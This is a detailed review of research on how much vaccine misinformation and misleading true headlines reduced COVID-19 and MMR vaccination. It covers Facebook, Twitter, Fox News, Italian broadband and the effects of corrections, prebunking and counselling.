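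A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, according to VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*. The effect did not differ significantly by party, age or earlier intentions, but it varied a great deal between items, and some false claims did not lower intentions at all. De Saint Laurent's null result doesn't contradict this average, because the groups, of about 420 people each, were far too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

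The other experiment tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people to find out which kinds of headline discourage vaccination. Separate raters judged whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar or favourable to a political party, and how far it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines discouraged vaccination more than true ones, but there was no clear difference between true and false headlines that suggested the same degree of harm.

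Allen and colleagues could not test every vaccine story on Facebook this way, so they used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links from the pattern in the tested headlines. The links were all about COVID-19 vaccines, were published in the first three months of 2021, and had more than 100 public shares. The researchers multiplied each link's predicted effect by its number of views in Facebook's data, then added up the results and divided by the platform's 233 million American users.

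Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false, out of context or partly false got 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Unflagged stories that implied the vaccines were harmful got hundreds of millions of views, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. By the study's estimate, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user and unflagged sceptical links by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

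These estimates come from roughly the following multiplication. The 500 million views are an assumption chosen to fit "hundreds of millions", and the two middle rows are calculated from the others.

| | Flagged links | Unflagged sceptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | 500 million (assumed) |
| Views per user | 0.037 | 2.15 |
| Fall in intention per view | about 1.3 points | about 1.1 points |
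| Fall in intention per user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

On these numbers, each view of a flagged link lowers vaccination intentions about a quarter more than a view of one of the unflagged stories. But flagged links got only one view for every 27 users, while the average user saw two of the unflagged stories.

The most-viewed link was the story about the doctor's death. The *Chicago Tribune* headline said "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and that the CDC was investigating. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but people who read only the headline would not have learned this. The link had 54.9 million views, from more than a fifth of Facebook's American users. If each view lowered intention by one point, the average drop across all 233 million users would be 0.24 points, nearly five times the estimate for all the flagged links together.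 Even if each view lowered intention by only 0.2 points, this one true story would have reduced average intention about as much as all the flagged links did.

### How far the estimate holds outside a survey

Survey participants are paid to look at the content they are shown, whereas a view on Facebook may mean only that a post crossed the screen while the user was looking for something else. An old experiment in Schmid, Altay and Scherer's review shows how much this difference can matter. Misleading food advertisements gave children false ideas about how much fruit the products contained when the children watched only the advertisements and were told to pay close attention. The experiment found no such effect when the advertisements appeared within a real television programme and the children were given no such instructions.

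If inattention halves the effect of every view, the estimate for unflagged links drops from 2.28 points to 1.14 and the estimate for flagged links drops from 0.05 to 0.025, so the ratio stays at 46. Errors that affect all links alike can therefore make both estimates much too high without changing the ratio between them. For flagged links to have the larger total effect, they would need to be dozens of times as persuasive per view as unflagged ones, and the experiments found no difference close to that size.

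The estimate adds up effects measured on participants who each saw one item, but many Facebook users saw several. Facebook's data give total views for each link, so they don't show how many of the views came from the same people. If a tenth of users had received all 500 million views, each would have seen about 21 stories, and adding the effects would imply that their intentions fell by 23 points, which is hard to believe. The views can't have been that concentrated, since the *Tribune* story alone reached a fifth of users, but there was certainly some overlap.

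Van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition increases belief most during the first few exposures, so later ones should add less. Loomba's five posts together lowered the "definitely" share by about six points, not far from the 7.5 points expected if five effects of 1.5 points simply added up. The two figures come from studies with different measures and comparison groups, so their similarity may not show that the effects add up this way.

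Allen's team asked about intentions just after people had read the headline, as did Loomba's and de Saint Laurent's. The effects of a single message often fade, and many people had months to wait before they could act on their intentions. Reports of the doctor's death came out in January 2021, when most American adults could not yet get a vaccine, and many would have to wait until April. If the effect halved every month, an eighth of it would be left by then. Nobody knows the real rate for these headlines, and new stories of the same kind may have kept people worried.

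Some omissions bias the estimate downward instead. The data cover only links on one platform, so they leave out videos, photographs, plain text posts and what readers told other people. VaccineNation describes the estimate as a lower bound for this reason. It is a lower bound on the amount of content, but the estimated effect per view could still be too high.

Flagged links got 8.7 million views while Facebook was pushing flagged posts down in people's feeds. Without that policy, they might have got many more. Ten times as many views would have raised their effect to about 0.5 points per user, still less than a quarter of the effect of the unflagged stories.

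### The estimate of three million people

Allen's team also estimated that about three million more Americans might have got a COVID-19 vaccine if they had not seen this content. A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people is equivalent to 5.3 million people changing their intention from yes to no. Allen explains in *Misleading headlines in mainstream media are more dangerous than outright fake news* (2024) that the team then assumed, from other research, that uptake is 60% of intention, which reduces the figure to 3.2 million.

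MIT Sloan calls this analysis exploratory, and Allen described the result to Penn Engineering as "a back-of-the-envelope estimate". It is subject to every uncertainty in the 2.28 points, and the 60% adds another. In the Polish follow-up study, uptake among willing people was about 40 percentage points higher than among undecided people and about 75 points higher than among unwilling people. Replacing the 60% with those figures gives 2.1 million or 4 million. The right figure could be lower still, because the 2.28 points are an average, and many people could become slightly less keen without any of them missing a vaccination.

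The experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated, and the 2.3-percentage-point reduction is an average over all Facebook users, including those who saw none of the vaccine-sceptical content. Some accounts present this as an effect on vaccination itself. Walsh, for example, quotes Allen as saying that people who saw the content were "2.3 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated".

No experiment has directly tested whether changes in intention carry over to vaccination. In the 64 trials that Schmid, Altay and Scherer reviewed, nobody checked whether misinformation changed vaccination, and only two tests measured any behaviour. In one, people who had seen misinformation about climate change were less likely to sign an environmental petition. In the other, vaccine misinformation did not affect whether people wrote a comment in reply. Ethics is one obstacle, because researchers who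 deceive participants must normally correct the deception afterwards. De Saint Laurent's team told participants at the end which headlines were false, so any later vaccinations would partly reflect the correction.

Even taken at face value, three million people are a small share of those who went unvaccinated. Allen and Rand write in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* that one in five Americans refused a COVID-19 vaccine. That is about 52 million of roughly 258 million adults, so these links would account for about 6% of refusals. Including television, videos, other platforms and the rest of the pandemic would raise the share by an unknown amount.

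### Which explanation the results support

The study is evidence against the idea that fabricated stories were the main reason Americans refused COVID-19 vaccines. It supports Budak and colleagues' view that few people see outright falsehoods, and implies that the news media played a much larger role. Allen and Rand draw that conclusion themselves, and want journalists and political leaders to face as much scrutiny as hoax websites. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko define misinformation more widely, so they can still count the result as evidence for the misinformation explanation, but on that reading most of the harm came from professional newsrooms.

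In this study, the news media seem to have mattered because of their audience rather than their reputation. Allen and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of headlines from mainstream outlets and those from low-quality websites. If that is right, the doctor's story could have deterred as many people from vaccination on an unknown website as it did in the *Chicago Tribune*, if 54.9 million people had seen it there. This counts somewhat against the idea that people are swayed mainly by sources they trust. But survey participants may barely have noticed where a headline came from, and the experiments did not test messages from a health minister or a family doctor.

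Mercier's account gets mixed support. People do seem hard to persuade, since a single false post shifted intentions by a point or two at most in the larger American experiments and had no detectable effect in de Saint Laurent's. But if misinformation only gave reasons to people who already objected, it should have had little effect on people who had planned to get the vaccine. Allen's team found no significant difference in its effect between those people and everyone else.

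## Whether exposure outside experiments lowers vaccination

The experiments with headlines measured survey answers rather than vaccinations. To find out whether vaccine-sceptical content prevents vaccinations, researchers compare vaccination rates among people or regions that saw different amounts of it. Exposure was not randomly assigned, so any difference in uptake may have another cause.

### Why a correlation is weak evidence

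In June 2021, 61% of American voters who regularly used Facebook had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 66% of voters overall, according to *Media use and vaccine resistance*. Facebook may have discouraged some people from getting vaccinated, but people who had already decided to refuse may also have joined its antivaccine groups.

Politics can create the same gap. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get the vaccine, and they tend to choose different news sources. A channel with a mostly Republican audience would have low uptake among its viewers even if it never mentioned vaccines.

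The correlations also don't all point the same way. *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy* (Leonforte, Nicosia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies, each with more than 1,000 adults. In a Croatian survey, people who got their information from social networks had much lower odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19 (odds ratio 0.36). In American surveys from 2012 to 2018, people who looked up health information online had higher odds of having had a flu vaccine (odds ratio 1.52), perhaps because they cared more about their health. Twenty-six of the 36 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the exposure or the refusal came first.

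### Twitter misinformation and the pace of vaccination

Comparing states avoids relying on people's memory of what they read. Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, collected 55 million tweets about vaccines from early 2021 and matched 1.67 million of the accounts to US states. They calculated the share of each account's vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility websites, then averaged these shares by state. States with higher averages vaccinated more slowly in the week of 19–25 March. The predicted pace differed by about 20% between the states with the least and the most misinformation.

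The country was then giving roughly 2.5 million doses a day, so a 20% drop means about one fewer dose per 100 people over that week. This is a difference in the pace of vaccination, at a time when many adults were not yet eligible. People who missed a dose in March may have received it in May.

The estimate adjusts for each state's Republican vote. The team also tried poverty, age, race and COVID-19 deaths, but left them out of the final model of uptake because they added little or overlapped with other factors. With only 50 states, other factors that might accompany the sharing of these links, such as weak health departments or low trust in doctors, are hard to rule out. Pierri and colleagues measured what residents posted, not what they saw, and acknowledge that hesitant people may post more misinformation.

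To check the order of events, researchers compared daily tweets with daily surveys of Facebook users in the same counties. When misinformation rose, hesitancy tended to rise two to six days later. This order makes it less likely that the tweets merely reflected hesitancy, but one event could have caused both. For example, bad news about a vaccine might produce tweets within hours and change survey answers within days. Reports of blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine set off a burst of links to low-credibility sites, according to research cited in *Auditing the impact of social media's policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

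A later study, *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* (Dong, Nixon and Gardner, 2024), used the same Twitter measure but found no significant relationship between misinformation and uptake in the 855 counties that had enough data. It looked at the share of each county's residents who were still unvaccinated in mid-December 2021, and took account of more local differences, including income, education, infections and earlier MMR coverage. The Republican vote was the strongest predictor. Perhaps misinformation had delayed some vaccinations without preventing them. But the study may also have missed a real effect, because links shared by a small group of users are a crude measure of what a county reads.

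#### An estimate of 750,000 refusals

Two members of Pierri's team later tried to measure exposure more directly. In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) used software to identify 2.2 million antivaccine tweets and locate them in US counties. They also counted how often people in each county retweeted people in every other county. When antivaccine tweets surged in one county, they treated other counties as more exposed if their residents often retweeted people there.

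Bollenbacher and colleagues estimate that these tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine between February and August 2021, lowering uptake across the US population by about 0.2 percentage points. Their model implies that 27 million Americans became unwilling to be vaccinated over those months, about 3% of them because of the tweets. They think other antivaccine messages, on Facebook, in traditional media and in conversation, probably explain much of the rest. Their model can't test this because it combines all other influences into a single term.

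The estimate is right only if nothing else that discourages vaccination spread between counties along the same routes as the retweets. Two checks support this assumption. The retweet links did not match the pattern of Facebook friendships between counties, and the effect vanished when the researchers shuffled the exposure figures among counties. However, they counted the retweets over the same months as the vaccinations. If people in a county turned against the vaccine in June and then began to retweet sceptics elsewhere, the model would count their county as highly exposed, even though the change of mind came first.

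The 27 million figure is even less reliable. In the model, people can become unwilling but never willing again, whereas many undecided and unwilling people in the Polish survey later got the vaccine. Also, as willing people get vaccinated, the unwilling make up a growing share of the unvaccinated, even if nobody changes their mind. The model's equation for that share includes only changes of mind, so its estimate of new hesitancy may include some of this increase.

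### Broadband in Italy after a court ruling

Natural experiments deal better with the problem that sceptics choose sceptical sources, because something other than people's opinions affects what they see. One began in March 2012, when a court in Rimini, Italy, ruled that the MMR vaccine had caused a child's autism and awarded the family compensation. Government lawyers did not attend the hearing, and the court's expert cited Wakefield's paper two years after *The Lancet* retracted it, according to *Giving Bad Science the Stamp of Approval*. A higher court later overturned the ruling, but Italians' Google searches for vaccines and autism had already risen about sevenfold.

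*Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news* (Carrieri, Madio and Principe, 2019) compared how vaccination changed after the ruling in regions with more and less broadband. If, for example, vaccination coverage fell by four points in a well-connected region and by one point in a poorly connected region, their method would attribute the three-point difference to better internet access. Broadband depended largely on old telephone lines and on how mountainous a region was, so parents' opinions about vaccines are unlikely to have determined who got it.

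After the ruling, MMR coverage fell by 1.44 percentage points more for every additional 10% of households that could get broadband. The estimates were similar for polio (1.23 points) and hepatitis B (1.55 points).

This estimate assumes that vaccination in well-connected and poorly connected regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. Past trends looked similar, and the researchers allowed for income and education. But their data run to 2016, and Italy had other vaccine scares in those years. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity* describes how the media wrongly linked deaths among elderly people to a flu vaccine in 2014 and a prosecutor in Trani opened an inquiry into vaccines and autism. A Milan court also blamed a child's autism on the six-in-one vaccine for babies. If these stories spread further in regions with better internet, the estimate includes their effects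 too. Between 2010 and 2015, national MMR coverage fell by about five points to 85.2%.

Oddly, coverage against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, fell by only 0.73 points per 10% of households, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Carrieri and colleagues suggest this is because misinformation mainly concerned compulsory vaccines, and Hib was only recommended. But the six-in-one vaccine protects against Hib as well as polio and hepatitis B, so a parent who refused it would have refused all three. The gap between the Hib result and the others may be due to chance, in which case the estimates are less precise than they look.

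Broadband also gave parents access to rebuttals and ordinary news, so the estimate covers all the effects of better internet access after the ruling. Some of what they read was probably accurate reporting of the ruling. The study is good evidence that the internet can make a scare worse, but this scare began with a court ruling, which major newspapers were the first to report.

### Fox News and channel numbers

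Fox News is a conservative American cable channel, and some of its presenters cast doubt on COVID-19 vaccines. Its audience leans Republican, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would be a poor way to measure its effect on vaccination. Economists instead compare areas where Fox has different channel numbers. As Ananyev, Poyker and Tian (2021) explain in *The safest time to fly*, Fox launched in 1996 and made separate deals with local cable companies, which usually gave it the place of a channel they already carried. People flicking through channels are more likely to stop at a low number, so some areas watch more Fox for a reason unrelated to their politics.

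Pinna, Picard and Goessmann (2022), in *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, applied this method to about 2,750 US counties. In May and June 2021, one more hour of Fox News a week for the average household lowered the number of people completing their vaccination each week by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 residents. If that continued for eight weeks, it would lower uptake by 3 to 6 percentage points. The effect appeared only among people under 65 and faded by the end of June.

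The method works only if the channel number affects vaccination solely through how much Fox people watch. It would fail if cable companies had given Fox better channel numbers in places that were already conservative. But the result held when the researchers adjusted for how counties voted in 1992 and 1996, before Fox could have influenced many voters. The result applies only to casual viewers, because loyal viewers will find Fox whatever its number.

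The size of the effect is harder to believe. In May and June 2021, nearly two in every 100 Americans completed their vaccination in an average week. In a county one standard deviation above the average in Fox viewing, households watched about four more hours of it a week. The study's estimate implies that such a county would have had 1.5 to 3.2 fewer completed vaccinations per 100 people each week, which is most or all of the national rate. Either the estimate is too high or it doesn't hold for a difference in viewing that large.

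Pinna and colleagues found no effect of Fox on flu vaccination, and conclude that it discouraged COVID-19 vaccination specifically. But their flu data come from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Fox had no clear effect on COVID-19 vaccination in that age group either, so we can learn little about younger people from the flu result. They also found no effect of the rival channels CNN and MSNBC, but channel numbers are so weakly related to viewing of those two that the method could easily miss an effect.

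Dong and colleagues found no significant relationship between Fox viewing and uptake by December 2021. They used actual viewing, not channel numbers, so other factors related to both viewing and vaccination could have biased their result. Still, if Fox mainly persuaded people to wait, we would expect a large effect in May and none in December.

### What happened when platforms removed content

If false posts lower vaccine uptake, removing them should raise it, provided that people then see fewer of them. The studies of removals did not measure uptake, but they provide evidence about whether people saw fewer false posts.

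Facebook removed one of its largest antivaccine pages on 18 November 2020 and banned false claims about COVID-19 vaccines two weeks later. Broniatowski and colleagues followed 114 antivaccine pages, where only administrators can post, and 92 antivaccine groups, where any member can. By February 2022 Facebook had removed 37 of the pages and 28 of the groups. The table compares activity after the removals began with the level projected from earlier trends. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the second divided by the first.

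| | Posts | Likes, comments and shares | Engagement per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antivaccine pages** | 49% of the predicted number | 73% (28% to 190%) | 1.5 times the predicted level |
| **Antivaccine groups** | 32% | 133% (105% to 169%) | 4.2 times |

Suppose 100 posts get 10,000 likes, comments and shares in a week, and Facebook then deletes half of the posts. Engagement should fall to about 5,000 if people react only to what appears in their feeds, but stay near 10,000 if they look for this material and find the 50 posts that remain. In the second case, demand limits exposure, so changing the supply makes little difference. Engagement in the groups fit the second case well. A simulation also matched the data best when the researchers assumed that people had moved to the remaining pages and groups. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which moderate less, became about three times as common.

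The evidence from the pages is much weaker, because the uncertainty range runs from a 72% fall in engagement to a near doubling. The policy's effect is also hard to isolate because the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived within weeks of it, and the surge of interest might have pushed engagement even higher if Facebook had removed nothing. Comparing antivaccine groups with provaccine groups helps a little, but the sample included only eight provaccine groups.

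Engagement figures also leave out people who read without reacting. If Facebook deletes a post that an undecided mother might have read, and she never sees another like it, the removal has worked for her, but the number of comments won't show that. The results are therefore better evidence about committed users than about the undecided people whom misinformation would have to persuade to lower uptake much.

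Removing content may also have drawbacks. Ruggeri and colleagues warn that blanket bans can drive people into private groups, where they are less likely to see corrections. Li and colleagues cite a study in which antivaccine rhetoric on Twitter increased after Facebook removed antivaccine groups.

#### Twitter's removals and their reversal

Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and from March 2021 it suspended accounts that repeatedly broke the rules. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets. The best-known American sceptics' share of vaccine tweets fell after the removals, but other sceptical communities' share grew by more. Sceptical communities together posted about 25% of vaccine tweets before the policy and about 60% by the end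 of 2022.

The researchers don't claim that the policy caused this rise. The share could also have grown because other people tweeted less about vaccines. By late 2022 most Americans who wanted the vaccine had got it and had less reason to tweet about it, while opponents still had grievances about mandates. Earlier research had found that Twitter's sudden removal of 70,000 accounts in January 2021 reduced misinformation, at least in the short term. Broniatowski and colleagues found that the targeted community posted less but other right-wing communities became more active.

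Twitter (now X) stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy on 23 November 2022. Li and colleagues compared the week before with the week after and found that the odds of a vaccine tweet being antivaccine had risen by a factor of 1.6. If 20% of these tweets had been antivaccine before, about 29% would have been afterwards. Much of the increase came from retweets, but people also wrote more new antivaccine tweets.

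This is some of the best evidence that moderation had been holding antivaccine content back. But it covers only two weeks and has no comparison platform. The antivaccine film *Died Suddenly* had also come out two days before the policy ended. It claimed that vaccines were killing people, and the claims that became more prominent in the tweets were about health risks. Over a longer period, what people shared on the platform seems to have changed little. *Declining information quality under new platform governance* (2025) found a slight but statistically significant drop in the quality of sources after Elon Musk took over in October 2022, both on the platform generally and among registered US voters.

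### How concentrated exposure is

A small minority of accounts posts most of the material that platforms try to remove. *Evaluating Twitter's COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Removal Policy* (2023) counted 7,084 accounts that often linked to misinformation, about one in a thousand of the 6.7 million that tweeted about vaccines. But this count doesn't measure how many people saw the links, since some accounts have far more followers than others.

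Reading can be just as concentrated. In the American data that Budak and colleagues cite, less than 1% of people consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content. Even if all of these people refused a vaccine because of this material, uptake would fall by less than one percentage point. The likely loss is smaller, because many of them would have refused anyway. Even a small loss could matter for measles if they live near each other.

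Other content, including the claim that MMR causes autism and the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor's death, reaches far more people. Someone can hear that claim on the evening news without visiting an antivaccine website. Exposure is therefore more concentrated when measured by visits to specialist sites than when measured by any contact with a discouraging story.

This distinction affects how to read the regional studies, which average exposure over everyone in a county or state. If antivaccine tweets double in a county, the same few hundred people may see twice as many, giving few others a reason to change their plans. Television and large newspapers reach many people who weren't looking for a reason to refuse. That may partly explain why the estimated effect on uptake is several points for one more weekly hour of Fox News, but only about 0.2 points for all the antivaccine tweets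 that Bollenbacher's team counted.

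## Whether correcting false beliefs raises vaccination

If false beliefs keep people from getting vaccinated, correcting those beliefs should raise vaccination rates. This is easier to test than the harm done by misinformation, because researchers can ethically give accurate information to a random half of a group of parents and then check their children's vaccination records.

A correction, like a false claim, affects vaccination only if people see it, believe it and act on it. Suppose a health department posts a rebuttal of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and MMR uptake doesn't change. If the parents who believed the claim never saw the rebuttal or weren't convinced by it, the result shows only that the rebuttal was weak. If they stopped believing the claim but still didn't vaccinate their children, something else is now stopping them. Even then, the claim may be the original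 cause, because it may have created distrust that outlasted the belief.

Many people who read a false claim never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check, according to *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), a review by Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Other corrections work for a while and then fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan thinks that politicians and sympathetic media often drown out corrections by repeating the false claim.

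### Trials that counted vaccinations

In 2024, Albarracín and her colleagues pooled 88 randomised trials in *Nature Human Behaviour* that measured vaccination itself. The trials covered 1,628,768 people in 17 countries and tested seven strategies: easier access, reminders, incentives, information, correction of misinformation, motivation, and training in practical skills. Taken together, the strategies multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.77), which would raise uptake from 50% to 60%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes this as a 50% higher chance of vaccination, but that would raise uptake from 50% to 75%.

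Easier access tripled the odds of vaccination. Incentives had a small effect, and providing information or correcting false beliefs had no detectable effect.

That is disappointing for anyone who expects fact-checking to restore coverage, but it doesn't show that correction has no effect. If each of the 88 trials had tested one strategy and the trials had been split equally among the strategies, only about a dozen would have tested correction. The analysis also found no statistically significant effect of reminders, which almost certainly work. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of intervention strategies to increase vaccination uptake*, a UK Health Security Agency summary of 20 systematic reviews, includes one that pooled 27 studies of a single written reminder about flu vaccination. The reminder raised the share vaccinated by 16% in relative terms, or by 9% in the most reliable studies.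 If the analysis missed an effect of that size for reminders, it could have missed one for correction too.

Few trials also mean wide margins of error. Another review in the British summary pooled four trials of decision aids, which help people weigh up whether to have a vaccine. The odds ratio was 1.56, but the confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 3.27. If uptake started at 50%, that range would include a fall to 43% and a rise to 77%.

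Information did better in a larger analysis in the same summary, where 85 of the studies tested education alone. The odds ratio was 1.33, which would raise uptake from 50% to 57%. The effect was clearest for young children's vaccines (1.50) and close to nothing for adults (1.07, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.33). But education includes more than correcting false beliefs. A leaflet that tells a father at what age his son's second MMR dose is due educates him without correcting anything false, and it may work much as a reminder does.

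*Information nudges for influenza vaccination*, a large trial in Finland, found no benefit from telling people how vaccination protects others through herd immunity. The researchers suggest that the idea may have been explained badly in the short format, or that people who were persuaded didn't act on it. They also suspect that such messages motivate people who already plan to get vaccinated but do little for the hesitant.

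### Whether corrections change beliefs

Corrections might fail to raise vaccination because they don't change beliefs. A much-cited result seemed to support this. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Man-pui Sally Chan and Albarracín pooled 205 results from experiments with 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful.

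Other researchers, led by L. H. Butler, objected that this average combined the amount by which a correction reduced false belief with the amount that remained. Suppose that people rate their belief in a claim on a ten-point scale. Those who have never seen the claim give it a 2, those who have seen it give it a 6, and those who have seen both the claim and a correction give it a 4. The correction has lowered belief by two points, and two points of false belief remain. Chan and Albarracín counted the reduction as positive and the remainder as negative, so in this example the average would be zero, although the correction had removed half of the error.

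In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defend the combined measure as a test of whether a correction overcomes the misinformation, and say they never suggested corrections had no effect. Measured on its own, the effect of a correction was 0.39 standard deviations. About 65% of people who read only the falsehood believed it more strongly than the average person who also read a correction. The true effect may be smaller, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers leave studies of failed corrections unpublished.

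Corrections change beliefs moderately. But many of these experiments first show people a false claim and then correct it, which is easier than changing a belief a parent has held for ten years. The evidence also doesn't include vaccination records.

### Nyhan's MMR experiment and the backfire effect

A correction that changed people's beliefs but not their plans to vaccinate would be more informative than one that failed to change their beliefs. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues reported a result close to this in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014). In the summer of 2011, they showed each of 1,759 American parents one of five texts or sets of pictures. One text, adapted from the CDC's website, explained that there was no evidence linking the MMR vaccine to autism. A control group read about the costs and benefits of feeding birds.

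Parents who read the correction had 45% lower odds of agreeing more strongly that some vaccines cause autism. But they were no more willing to give MMR to a future child, and among the third with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the share who were "very likely" to do so fell from 70% to 45%. Nyhan and colleagues think these parents defended their attitude by thinking of other worries.

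This group averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most favourable, and most of those in the control group still expected to use the vaccine, so they were not committed opponents. The other parents who read the correction became slightly more willing, if anything, but most were already so willing that they had little room to improve.

None of the three other messages raised intentions to vaccinate either. One described the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, another showed pictures of sick children, and the third told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles. The pictures increased belief in the autism link, and the story increased fear of side effects. Written messages of any kind may be a poor way to persuade hesitant parents, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about autism beliefs in particular.

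The drop in intention became famous as an example of a "backfire effect", in which correcting people makes matters worse. Later attempts to find the effect have mostly failed. Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017), in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, gave the same text to a new sample of American parents. Among those who didn't also do a psychological exercise, average intention on a six-point scale was 5.12 after the correction and 5.05 after the passage about birds. But this time the text didn't change belief in the autism link either, so the study can't show how changing that belief affects intentions. It was also a weak test of backfire among hostile parents, because only 38 of the 585 participants had clearly negative attitudes.

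Another worry was that repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar, and so more believable. An experiment with 120 people had found that a list of vaccine "myths and facts" increased false beliefs a week later. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in the UK. The list reduced misconceptions, and none of the formats they tried backfired, either immediately or after a week. One of these formats repeated the myths and labelled them false without giving the facts, and it should have been the most likely to backfire.

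Nyhan himself now considers backfire effects extremely rare, so a health department has little reason to fear that a rebuttal will do harm. It has even less reason to expect that a rebuttal will lead many more people to get vaccinated, because the 2014 study also found that the correction changed a belief without raising intention to vaccinate, and that finding doesn't depend on backfire. Mercier's account predicts this finding, since taking away one reason would leave the reluctance in place.

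### Warnings before exposure

Van der Linden and others who stress misinformation respond to these results by arguing that corrections come too late. They favour "prebunking", also called psychological inoculation, in which people learn how manipulative messages work before they meet one. For example, a short video on a harmless topic might show how one tearful testimony can make a rare event seem common. Someone who has watched it should then be harder to fool with a similar story about a vaccine.

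Researchers usually judge prebunking by whether people get better at telling true from false. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, pools results on the three outcomes in its title, none of which is vaccination. *A systematic review of communication interventions for countering vaccine misinformation* rates warnings about misinformation as promising and the results of debunking as mixed, but recommends trials that measure vaccine uptake instead of knowledge and attitudes.

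Few trials have tested whether prebunking raises vaccination. Ruggeri and colleagues looked for studies of social media interventions that recorded real-world behaviour, and were left with 11 after excluding those without outside validation. None of the 11 tested prebunking on its own and then counted vaccinations. The closest was a study in Israel, where mothers of teenage girls saw Facebook adverts about the HPV vaccine that included some elements of prebunking. Vaccination rose among families in the second-lowest quarter by socioeconomic status, fell in the lowest quarter and didn't change in the upper half. This pattern has no obvious explanation and may be due to chance, which is more likely to produce such results when a sample is split into several groups. The adverts also answered mothers' concerns directly, so even a clear success would not have shown that prebunking was responsible.

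Prebunking could still work, but to do much good it would have to cover misleading emphasis as well as falsehood, because the most-viewed vaccine story in Allen's Facebook data was the true one about the doctor's death.

Two of the 11 studies had more encouraging results. Both were randomised trials of websites that gave pregnant women interactive social media features as well as information about vaccines. In one trial, more of the women got vaccinated, and in the other, their babies spent fewer days behind the vaccination schedule.

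### Conversations with new parents in Quebec

Motivational interviewing, a counselling style first developed for treating problem drinking, goes further in the same direction. The counsellor draws out a person's own reasons and offers information only with permission. Suppose a mother worries that several vaccines at once will overwhelm her baby's immune system. A fact-checker would tell her that this is false, whereas a counsellor would first ask what she has heard and acknowledge that she wants to protect the baby. The counsellor would then ask whether she would like to know what researchers have found and, if she agreed, correct the belief and ask what she makes of the evidence.

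Arnaud Gagneur, a paediatrician in Quebec, and his colleagues had counsellors talk to parents in maternity wards in the first days after a birth. In an early study of 2,389 families, mothers' intention to vaccinate rose by 15 percentage points after the conversation. At seven months, vaccination coverage was about seven points higher among these babies than in a comparison group. If both figures are right, roughly half of the increase in intention led to vaccination. In a later study at several hospitals, intention rose by 12 points.

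The mothers may have reported a stronger intention to vaccinate partly out of politeness, since they had just spent time with a sympathetic person who plainly favoured vaccines. Politeness can't explain vaccinations months later, but families in the early study were not randomly assigned to have the conversation, so the two groups of babies may have differed in other ways.

Randomised trials have not settled the question. One review in the UK Health Security Agency's summary found that various motivational approaches raised vaccination by 7% in relative terms, with an interval from a 22% fall to a 45% rise. Educational approaches had a similar average effect (10%) with a much narrower interval (4% to 16%). Results varied widely across the motivational trials, as expected if the method's effect depends on who does the talking and when. The Quebec parents had newborns and a first appointment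 two months away, while many of the adults in other trials had been deciding about flu vaccines for years.

### Clinicians who announce that a vaccine is due

A doctor can also raise vaccination by taking a presumptive approach. The doctor says that the child is due for a vaccine today and assumes that the parent will agree, instead of asking what the parent would like to do. The parent can still object, and the discussion starts if they do.

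The British summary includes a review of six American trials that trained clinicians to talk about the HPV vaccine. The trials covered 245,295 people, and the training raised uptake by 5.2 percentage points on average. The gain was 9.1 points when clinicians learned to make announcements and 2.3 points when they learned to hold a more open conversation.

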